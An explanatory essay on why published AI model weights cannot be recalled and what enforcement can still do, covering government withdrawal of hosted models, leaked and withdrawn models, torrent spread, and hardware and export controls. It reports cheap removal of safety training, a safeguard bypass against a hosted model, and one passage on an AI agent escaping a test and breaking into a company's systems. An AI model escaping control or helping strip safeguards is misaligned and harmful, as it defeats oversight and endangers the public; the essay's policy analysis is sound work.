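# Why open weight release cannot be undone, and what that means for enforcement before publication

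## What open weight release is and what enforcement would try to achieve

An open weight release makes an AI model's weights available for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Together with the architecture, which fixes how those numbers combine, they make up the entire working model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking for permission.

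The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence initiated by governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights file takes only some storage and bandwidth. This is why open weights are so useful to universities, small firms and poorer countries, which can study and adapt a model they could never have trained. The ease of copying also creates an unusual problem for a government that wants to limit who has such a model.

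Many people who use AI never handle a model's weights. They use a hosted model, which runs on the servers of its developer or another provider, through a chat application or a programming interface. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through hosted models and downloadable weights, to releases that also include the training data and code. Only the last of these is "open source" in the usual sense. Meta's Llama models, for example, have downloadable weights but come without training code and under a restrictive licence. The point on this scale that matters most for enforcement is where the weights become public, because the developer then loses all operational control, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

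### What the developer gives up

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do with a model it is running: monitor its use, limit request rates, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. A developer loses all of these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded.

The host of a model can monitor its use because each request passes through the host's machines. The host can log the request, check who sent it and notice a pattern over weeks. Downloaded weights run on somebody else's computer and send nothing back. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers can no longer observe or trace what people use the model for. Users can also remove any marking that labels its output as machine-made, which makes it harder to work out after an incident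 which model was involved.

A developer that releases weights openly also loses the power to refuse users or requests. A host can close an account and run filters that block dangerous requests. A developer can ship the same filters with open weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone with the model can trivially switch them off. Refusals trained into the weights are a little harder to remove. Still, Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can hope for is to make removing them onerous.

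The $200 figure may not apply to the newest models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* attributes the risk from the largest open models mainly to well-resourced actors, who have the means to run and retrain them. But only one such actor has to strip a model's safeguards, because the stripped copy is as easy to share as the original.

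Repair and withdrawal are the powers that matter once something has gone wrong, and Casper and colleagues illustrate them with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people now download it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. If gpt-oss-120b had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected file but could not have made anyone use it.

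### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can use a host's powers by giving the host orders. The clearest case so far began on 9 June 2026, when the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

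Three days later, Anthropic received a directive from the US government. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

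Access then came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile worked on the fault that had led to the order, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. In nineteen days Anthropic had withdrawn two hosted models, restored one to selected users and repaired the other's safeguards. It had also monitored the models while they were in service,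 and had required Fable 5 customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards.

Anthropic objected that the technique exposed only minor, already known flaws, and found in its tests that several weaker models could identify the same ones. Whether or not the order was sensible, it had its intended effect. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the case that a government can withdraw a commercially hosted frontier model at any time, by administrative order and without notice.

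Suppose Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June and received the same letter on the 12th. It could comply fully by shutting down its own service, deleting its own file and asking Hugging Face to take down the page, but every copy made in those three days would still run as before. Anthropic could not sort the holders by nationality, because it would not know who they were, and no new classifier would reach their copies. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* says an export control "only works on something that lives in one place". The Commerce Department would have to find each holder and send each a separate order, and many of them would be outside American jurisdiction.

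The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model called GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as something any business could download and run on its own hardware, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). GLM-5.2 may not have matched Mythos 5, but a letter to Z.ai could not take back the copies users had already downloaded.

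American export law, like the practical means of control, is easiest to apply to weights while they are still private. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, since the user never sees the weights, while handing over the weights themselves probably does count. On that reading, weights should be easier to control than access to a hosted model. But the export rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation, and freely downloadable weights fit that exemption much better than a hosted model does. A January 2025 rule would have controlled weights directly, but only those of closed models, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

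### How firm the claim of irreversibility is

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) states that once weights are available for download, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". More than 100 experts guided the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The first edition, published in 2025, made the same judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release.

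This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the list of documents suggests, because some of them share authors. Yoshua Bengio and Stephen Casper, for instance, both worked on the 2026 report and on the paper about open technical problems. The main support for the claim is how copying works. A copy on a stranger's disk does not depend on the original, and nobody keeps a register of who has one.

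Bengio and colleagues grant that sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, and that removal is a significant barrier to casual misusers. Determined people can still get the weights if someone has stored a copy or put up a mirror (a copy hosted by someone other than the original publisher). Strictly speaking, a release becomes irreversible only once a copy exists outside the releaser's control. If the publisher took the file down before anyone downloaded it, there would be nothing to recall. Cases of withdrawn weights are the best evidence of how long publishers have to do this.

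The holders of released weights may include governments as well as individuals. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading AI developer to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run them, because open models are a hedge that "no producer government can switch off". An attempt to recall a powerful model could therefore meet opposition from governments that had stored it deliberately.

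### Three aims and one argument

The enforcer is the party trying to uphold a limit on training or release. It might be a national regulator, a group of states acting under an agreement, or one state acting against a developer in another. It might have any of three distinct goals.

An enforcer might want recall, which means getting all copies of the published weights deleted or returned. Recall has to be very nearly complete to be worth much, because even if the enforcer destroys 999 of 1,000 copies, anyone with the last one can make the other 999 again.

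Enforcement might aim to punish the releaser, meaning the person, firm or state body that published the weights. This can remain feasible after publication, since the releaser can often be identified and located. A fine can pay for damage, and a conviction can keep the same people from releasing something worse later, but neither removes the copies other people already have.

Enforcement might instead aim to prevent publication, so that there are no copies to track down. There is a case for putting this aim first.

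1. Once weights are public, nobody can recall all the copies.
2. The harm that the enforcer wants to prevent comes from the copies, and not from anything the releaser does later.
3. Punishing the releaser after publication therefore comes too late to prevent that harm.
4. So enforcement that aims to prevent the harm must work before publication.

The argument for enforcement before publication depends as much on the claim about where the harm comes from as on the claim that released weights cannot be recalled, though the first gets less attention. Its main support comes from Toh and Jain, who note that other people can retrain downloaded weights, remove their safeguards, build them into autonomous systems and pass the result on, all without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. Imprisoning the releaser the day after publication would prevent none of this. Some releasers' later conduct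 does matter, such as that of a firm that keeps publishing improved versions, but stopping that firm prevents harm only from future releases, not from the weights it has already published.

The argument also assumes that the release adds some harm. Bengio and colleagues call this marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises the danger above what existing models and other technologies already pose. If equally capable weights are already in circulation, enforcement may have little left to prevent. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that a series of releases can each look acceptable by this test and still add up to a large increase in risk.

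A more serious gap lies between the last two steps. After publication, an enforcer can do more than punish the releaser. It can also act against the users of the copies or the companies that rent out the hardware the largest models need, and potential victims can strengthen their defences. These measures may reduce the harm considerably, even if they cannot rule it out. The conclusion is therefore strongest where a single misuse would be a disaster, and weaker where the enforcer would be content with reducing misuse.

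Even where the conclusion holds, it leaves open how enforcement should work before publication. Preventive action stops training or publication whatever the releaser wants, for example by cutting off a developer's computing power. A deterrent threat is a promise of punishment meant to make the releaser choose not to publish. The punishment would come after publication, but the threat has its effect earlier, while the releaser is still deciding. The four steps therefore give no reason yet to prefer physical or legal prevention to threats.

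The June order worked partly as a threat. Lutnick named the penalties, and Anthropic turned off its own models; the Commerce Department did not shut down any servers itself. A similar letter to a developer about to publish its weights might also work, if the developer feared the penalties and believed they would be imposed. If Anthropic had defied the order on 12 June, the government could still have gone to court or to the data centres the next day, and the models would still have been there to switch off. But if a developer defies such a letter by publishing its weights, the government can punish the developer but cannot get the weights back.

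## How published weights spread and what happened when publishers withdrew them

A release usually begins with an upload to a hub, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, keeps each model in a Git repository, a folder that records changes to its files, as *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) explains. The repository holds the weights, which publishers of large models split into several files, and the small configuration files a program needs to load them. Hugging Face had 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million by August, according to theCUBE Research.

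Anyone can then download the folder, and the publisher soon can't tell how many copies exist. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open language models, warns that a large deployment can register as a single download, because a company may download the files once and then use only its own copy. Cloud services may also keep stored copies, and some traffic goes through other hubs, such as ModelScope in China. Automated software tests inflate the count by downloading the same small models repeatedly. A publisher that wanted its weights back would have a download count, but it wouldn't know who holds the weights or reliably how many holders there are.

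Copying is quick even for the largest models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of Kimi K3's weights as 1.56 terabytes, or 12.48 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the shortest possible download time. The table repeats the calculation for VibeVoice 7B, a 17.6-gigabyte speech model that Microsoft published and later withdrew.

| Connection | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | VibeVoice 7B (17.6 GB) |
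|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 21 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 3.5 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 35 hours | 23 minutes |

Real downloads take longer because hubs and networks rarely deliver the full speed of the line. A well-connected data centre could still have Kimi K3 within the hour, and a household with an ordinary connection could have it within a few days. Seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, when Willison wrote about the release on the day the weights came out. Some of them may have had the files in advance. The weights fit on one consumer hard drive, although running the model takes far more expensive hardware.

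### Mirrors and torrents

Someone who wants a model to stay available can put up a mirror, often on the same hub. On Hugging Face, the volunteer-run *backups* account keeps spare copies of other people's models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion weights. The volunteer writes on the account's page that the copies should not use up additional storage and adds "please don't delete this org, HF!" Hugging Face could remove the whole account at any time, and a court could order it to do so.

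BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users' computers, removes this dependence on a host. The software divides a file into pieces of equal size and calculates a hash of each one (Cohen, 2008, *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification*). A hash is a short number computed from the data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different number. When someone downloads a piece, their software checks its hash, tells the other downloaders that the piece is available and can start sending it to them. A rush of demand therefore brings in more computers to serve the file, whereas it would slow down an ordinary website.

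A downloader still has to find other people who are sharing the file. BitTorrent originally relied on a tracker, a server that keeps a list of who is sharing each file, and an enforcer could try to shut that server down. *DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg, 2008) describes a replacement that spreads the list over the users' own machines, so that "each peer becomes a tracker" and there is no central server to close. *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files* (Hazel and Norberg, 2008) describes how users can get the file that describes the download from each other instead of from a website. They then need only a magnet link, a line of text whose only essential part is a hash, typically 40 characters long. The user's program looks up the hash, finds people who have the model and gets everything else from them. Deleting a forum post that contains a magnet link doesn't remove the weights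 from those people's machines.

Hashes also let people check whether a stranger's copy is genuine. If a page they trust lists the hash of the original weights, they can compute the hash of their own file and compare the two, however many times the file has been copied. A hub could also search its servers for files with a listed hash and delete them, but it would find only exact copies, and people often alter open weights.

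The most common alterations are quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face and traced them to only 299 base models. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A later report from the company, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448 and growing by about 200 a day. Some derivatives contain only the changes and are useless without the original, but others are complete models. To recall Qwen, Alibaba would also have to find the complete models and everyone who had downloaded them.

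### The odds of a complete recall

Suppose that 1,000 people hold a model's weights, that the publisher asks them all to delete the files, and that each one does so with probability 0.99. That would be remarkable obedience. If the holders decide independently, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043, or about 0.004%

This is one chance in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive. For a 50% chance that no copies survive, each holder would need to be 99.93% likely to delete the weights.

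The number of holders matters as much as how likely each one is to comply. If each holder has a 99% chance of complying, the chance of complete recall is 37% with 100 holders and 90% with ten. This is the best argument for withdrawing a mistaken release quickly, before more people download it.

Real holders don't all act independently, as the calculation assumes, and this can make complete recall more or less likely. One decision by a hub can remove hundreds of mirrors at once. In the extreme case where all 1,000 copies are either deleted together or kept together, the chance of complete recall rises to 99%. But if 990 holders are certain to comply and ten are certain to refuse, the chance is zero, even though the average compliance rate is still 99%. Some people also save a model because they hear that it is about to disappear.

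So 0.004% is an illustration, not a forecast. Whether or not the decisions are independent, the chance of complete recall cannot exceed the chance that the holder least willing to delete does so. Thousands of anonymous downloaders in many countries very likely include someone who is unwilling.

### Three withdrawn models

Large technology companies have tried to take back models that many people wanted, and three cases are well enough documented to compare.

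| Model | Time in circulation before the company acted | Reason | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Less than three weeks after the leak | Unauthorised distribution | The full model, by BitTorrent |
| Microsoft's WizardLM-2, 2024 | A few hours | A missed safety test | Copies on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Microsoft's VibeVoice 7B, 2025 | Nine or ten days | Uses that Microsoft had not intended | The full weights and the code to run them |

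On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, under a noncommercial licence, and about a week later a torrent of them appeared on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. The Vice article *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak, stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers and appeared to be sending takedown requests.

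In one such request, sent to GitHub on 20 March, Meta (2023) claimed copyright and named a single repository, llama-dl. It added that most of the copies other users had made of that repository probably infringed too, so GitHub acted against the entire network of 403 repositories. But GitHub had no control over the torrent. In June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta that the full model was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, though a single careless or disloyal recipient could have caused the leak.

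WizardLM-2 is the best test of how fast a publisher has to act to withdraw a model before it is copied. A team at Microsoft Research Asia released this language model in April 2024, and Microsoft deleted it within hours. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) quotes the team's apology for forgetting the toxicity testing that the company required before release. Microsoft withdrew the model because of the missed test, not because of a known danger. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. The team's own channel on Discord, a chat service, apparently even had a link to a list of mirrors. Neither article mentions any attempt to have the mirrors removed, so the case shows how quickly people copy a model they want, but not much about how well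 the copies would survive such an attempt.

Microsoft withdrew parts of VibeVoice, its text-to-speech model, after seeing actual misuse. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with four different speakers and imitate a voice from a short recording. Microsoft released the first version on 25 August 2025 and the larger 7B weights a day later. On 5 September, the company announced on its project page (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025) that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the text-to-speech code. It also took down the 7B weights, though it still links to a smaller version's weights.

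Volunteers had already saved both the code and the weights. Two sources date the backup to 4 September but disagree about whether Microsoft had removed the original by then. It had, according to the log in a community copy of the project, posted by brenth82 in *VibeVoice*. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* page, which offers the 7B weights as part of a larger mirror, puts the removal on the 5th. The order matters little, because anyone who had downloaded the files in the previous week could have restored them. AEmotion Studio's mirror, which also includes the code Microsoft removed, was copied from that backup rather than from Microsoft's original.

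Microsoft was in a weaker legal position over VibeVoice than Meta had been over LLaMA. Meta had kept the right to decide who could distribute its weights, which gave it grounds for a copyright complaint. Microsoft had published VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files. AEmotion Studio states that this licence still applies to the weights already released, and Microsoft would probably struggle to argue otherwise. A developer that releases weights under a permissive licence gives up the legal means of recalling them as well as the practical means. A government could still ban the copies by law, but it could not simply rely on the developer's copyright.

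### Models that few people want

These three cases are a biased sample. They became known because people wanted the models enough to save them, and a model that vanished unnoticed would not have made the news. We can't conclude from these cases that published weights always survive without knowing what happens to the rest.

Most models on Hugging Face attract little interest. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and that the top 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Hugging Face's March 2026 report puts only about half of models below 200 downloads, so the two reports probably used different methods, but use is very concentrated by either count. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. *Learning From the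 Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, started with 2.67 million repositories and kept only 66,909 after excluding those that were very new, very small or had fewer than two likes.

If the publisher of one of these obscure models deleted it, there might well be no other copy. People who download a model may not keep it, and some downloads come from automated systems that discard the file straight away.

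The closest thing to a count of surviving deleted models comes from Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to depict real people, because users were making sexual images of those people without their consent. Many of the banned files were adapters, small sets of extra weights that change what a larger model produces. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and users organised on Discord to save them, helped by Civitai's advance notice and by software that moved the files to Hugging Face in batches. A 404 Media reporter checked a list of the deleted models, supplied by the researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, against the search page of the users' archive and found more than 5,000 of them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

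The reporter found about one in ten of the deleted models, after archivists with advance warning had made a determined effort to save them. This is a minimum, because the search could not find private copies or mirrors that the archive had not listed. The archivists had also disguised the files on Hugging Face under names like "Test model", and a visitor could find the right one by entering its original name or hash on a separate search page. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) concludes that models released into open ecosystems "cannot be fully recalled". This is true of the collection as a whole, but the reporter did not find most of the deleted models, and the ban may have done a great deal of good for someone whose likeness was in one of those.

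Torrents can also become unavailable, because a file can be downloaded in full only while the people online have all its pieces between them. Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues (2009), in *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability*, followed more than 46,000 torrents and reported that 38% became unavailable within the first month. In 64% of torrents, however, the loss was temporary, because earlier downloaders came back online with the whole file. More recent measurements suggest that a few people can be enough to keep a file available. *Heterogeneous download times in bandwidth-homogeneous BitTorrent swarms* (2021) reports that 97% of the groups sharing a file, when their size was stable, had fewer than five members, and that even groups this small often included someone with a complete copy. A torrent with nobody online doesn't show that a recall has succeeded, since someone may still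 have the file on a disk that is switched off.

The claim that nobody can recall published weights therefore holds only if somebody wants to keep them available, which BitTorrent and mirrors make easy. Many people will want to do so for a powerful general-purpose model. Size seems to deter fewer of them than one might expect. According to Hugging Face, leading models with more than 100 billion weights get about a quarter as many downloads as those with 1 to 9 billion. The company also reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release, which is when a publisher would be trying to withdraw it.

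Withdrawal is more likely to work for a specialised model. A university laboratory might learn that a small biology model is dangerous a few hours after uploading it, when perhaps a dozen people have downloaded it. If the laboratory deleted the model at once and asked the downloaders it could identify to delete their copies, it might eliminate them all. This would be worth trying even though the laboratory could not prove that nobody else had a copy.

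None of these publishers had the backing of a government determined to suppress the copies. Meta relied on copyright notices, and its reasons for pursuing LLaMA must have weakened when it released the weights of its successor, Llama 2, that July. Microsoft seems to have done little more than delete its own pages. Civitai wanted to satisfy payment companies and had no authority over what its former users did elsewhere. A state could threaten holders with prison and order every hub in its jurisdiction to search for the files, which might leave far fewer copies in public view than any of these companies did. To remove every copy, it would also have to reach disks abroad whose owners nobody has identified, and act faster than Microsoft, which took only a few hours to withdraw WizardLM-2.

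## What authorities can still do after publication

A government that cannot destroy every copy of a model may still be able to keep most people from using it. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a ban on published weights would not be pointless, noting that governments outlaw guns and child sexual abuse images without expecting to eliminate either. MacCarthy expects a ban on a dangerous model to drive it underground, where ordinary companies and users would find it about as unattractive as other things on the dark web.

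Open model weights are more like child sexual abuse images than guns, because weights and images are both files that anyone can copy for free. Copies of the images have survived decades of policing, but large platforms search for and delete them, possession can mean prison, and most internet users never see one.

The harm a published model does depends on whether copies exist, how easily people can find a working one, and how much computing power they have to run it. An enforcer has little hope of eliminating the copies but can make them harder to find and more expensive to run. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which is sceptical of restrictions, asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or "only controls who can use it easily". That criticism is fair if the aim is to make the capability disappear, but for many kinds of harm, the number of people who can use a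 model easily is most of what matters.

A ban on a published model could greatly reduce fraud but do little to prevent a biological attack. Suppose 1,000 people would use the model for fraud and ten would use it to try to make a biological weapon. The ban makes the model inconvenient to get and run, so 950 of the fraudsters and one of the ten would-be weapon makers give up. If the fraudsters were all equally active, fraud falls by 95%. The danger of a biological attack falls by about a tenth, or by less if the person who gave up was the least capable.

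### Hubs and hosts

The simplest measure is to order the big hubs to remove the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control after release. A hub can take down the official page and the mirrors it knows about, or keep the model available but check who downloads it. Either step would deter people who want to get a model running quickly, which is probably most people.

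Removing the weights from a hub does not stop anyone who already has them, or anyone willing to use a torrent or a hub in another country. MacCarthy argues that misusers would have to get a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban can reach. MacCarthy underestimates BitTorrent, but the argument is closer to the truth for the largest models, because anyone who downloads one still needs somewhere to run it.

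Most people who use a very large open model therefore reach it through a host, which has nearly all the powers that the developer gave up. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on AI but argues that the firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act against misuse. An enforcer could require every host in its jurisdiction to screen requests to a dangerous model or stop offering it. Many legitimate users would then be in much the same position as users of a closed model.

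Cloud firms also rent out bare machines on which customers can run whatever they like, so a firm may not know that a customer has loaded a banned model. It could check customers' identities and ask what the machines are for, but a careful criminal would lie. Inspecting the machines would catch more criminals, but it would reduce the confidentiality that hospitals and banks pay for.

These orders have no force outside the country that issues them. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that an American ban on Chinese models would put only American researchers at a disadvantage, because the rest of the world would keep using them. MacCarthy agrees that hosts and users outside American jurisdiction are the real gap, and proposes cooperation with China, whose police already work with American police against child abuse networks and scam centres. Both governments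 regard child abuse and scams as crimes, but they might not agree that a particular model is dangerous, especially if it is one of China's most successful exports.

### The hardware a copy needs

Even when anyone may download a model, the hardware needed to run it can limit its use. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which occupy 1.4 terabytes of memory at four bits each. A program running the model normally has to hold all of them in fast memory, with extra room for the user's conversation. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone require 18 of them. Since H100s usually come in servers of eight, running Kimi K3 would take three servers.

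The table gives the minimum number of chips for the weights at different levels of compression, and for hypothetical smaller models that might one day match Kimi K3's abilities.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 at 16 bits a weight | 5.6 TB | 70 | 20 |
| Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 18 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 at 2 bits | 0.7 TB | 9 | 3 |
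| Successor a tenth the size, at 4 bits | 140 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Successor a hundredth the size, at 4 bits | 14 GB | 1 | 1 |

Few individuals own three such servers, but they can rent them. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, 24 chips would cost $72 an hour, or about $52,000 a month. That might deter a small fraud ring that wanted to send messages around the clock, but a single five-hour session would cost only $360. Hardware costs therefore limit sustained use much more than occasional use, and a person planning one very destructive act may need only occasional use. The obstacle for that person would be any check the cloud firm makes on its customers.

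Compression lowers the hardware requirement, but the published files already average about four and a half bits a weight, which limits further savings. Going down to two bits would halve the memory again, but models usually make more mistakes when compressed that far.

A patient user can also keep the weights on a disk and read them as needed. If a program had to read all 1.4 terabytes for each fragment of a word, a disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second would take 200 seconds per fragment, and an answer of 1,000 fragments would take more than two days. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each fragment. If that part were a twentieth, the answer would take under three hours. That is too slow for a business, but someone with one important question might wait.

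Smaller successors are a bigger threat to the hardware barrier. Developers keep finding ways to fit a given ability into fewer weights. One is distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anyone who can run Kimi K3 can use it as the teacher, and Moonshot AI could not stop them. If the memory needed for Kimi K3's level of ability halved every year, after five years it would be 44 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100. If chip prices fell as well, the cost would drop even faster. Restricting hardware can give an enforcer a few years, but the restriction has to cover cheaper and more common machines each year to have the same effect.

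*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, "but only at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended its chip rules to rented computing. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing time was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy American chips could therefore rent them in a third country without one. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that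 they know will provide large amounts of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

This significantly limits the computing available to Chinese companies, but it would hardly affect someone running a copy of Kimi K3. The threshold for a large volume is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a company would have to rent around 760 of them to reach the threshold, more than thirty times the 24 chips in the example above. A control at this level can slow the training of new models or a service with many users, but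 it does not reach a small group with one copy or apply to a fraudster in Ohio.

### Users and altered copies

Police can also pursue the people who misuse a model. Fraud and hacking are already crimes, so this needs no new law and places no burden on anyone else. Although the developer gets no record of how downloaded weights are used, criminals leave other evidence, such as payments, rented servers and messages to their victims. The police may well catch a fraudster without learning which model wrote the messages.

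Prosecution doesn't reach people whom the police cannot identify or whose governments protect them, and it usually comes after the damage. It also does little to deter a state or someone who expects to die in the attack. A government could make possession of the weights a crime so that police could intervene earlier, but they would have to find a file on a private disk. Such a ban would probably lead universities and security companies to delete their copies long before criminals did.

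Searches for exact copies miss altered models, so tools for tracing a model's origin could help both the police and the hubs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes methods for inferring which original model an altered one came from, and for marking weights so that a copy stays recognisable after changes. Researchers have also proposed a searchable map of public models and their relationships. With such tools, a hub that had to remove Kimi K3 could also look for models derived from it.

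According to the framework, people can defeat these methods with some effort. The methods also work only on weights that an investigator can examine, on a public site or a seized machine. For private copies, developers have to rely on indirect evidence. If people start trying to misuse a company's hosted model in a new way, others are probably trying the same thing with open models that nobody is monitoring.

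### Obsolescence and better defences

A published model loses much of its value as better ones appear. Users move on, hosts stop offering the old model, and eventually everyone may stop sharing the torrent. An enforcer might hope to wait the problem out.

But the old weights can still do everything they could do when they were released. A model that could plan a certain attack in 2026 can still plan it in 2036, on cheaper hardware. It may also become more capable, because users can train it further or connect it to newer tools. The framework describes removing dangerous material from training data as one of the most durable safeguards for open weights, though a model can still use a dangerous fact it never learned if someone supplies it through a search tool.

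How quickly a model becomes obsolete also depends on who is using it. An office worker will replace it with the best model on the market, but a criminal needs the best one that will neither refuse nor report the request. If all the newer models are hosted and well guarded, an old open model could remain the criminal's best option for years. A newer open model would make the old one matter much less, but only by giving the criminal something better.

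A model's abilities become less dangerous when their targets are better protected. Suppose a model can exploit a flaw in a web browser. Once the browser's maker has fixed the flaw and people have installed the update, the model can no longer use it against their machines, though a hospital with ten-year-old software is as exposed as before. Biological defences tend to take longer. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked an open Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not report whether the answer would have worked. If it would have, no software update could remove the danger, but companies that make DNA to order could refuse to supply what was needed. The framework lists checks on DNA orders among the measures that raise the level of risk a society can absorb.

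Open models can strengthen defences, and an order to remove one from hubs and hosts takes it away from security teams that obey the law, while attackers can keep their copies. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which used the open model GLM-5.2 in its response. The commentary takes this as evidence that open models help defenders as well as attackers. One incident is not enough to tell which side gains more, and Hugging Face might have managed with another model.

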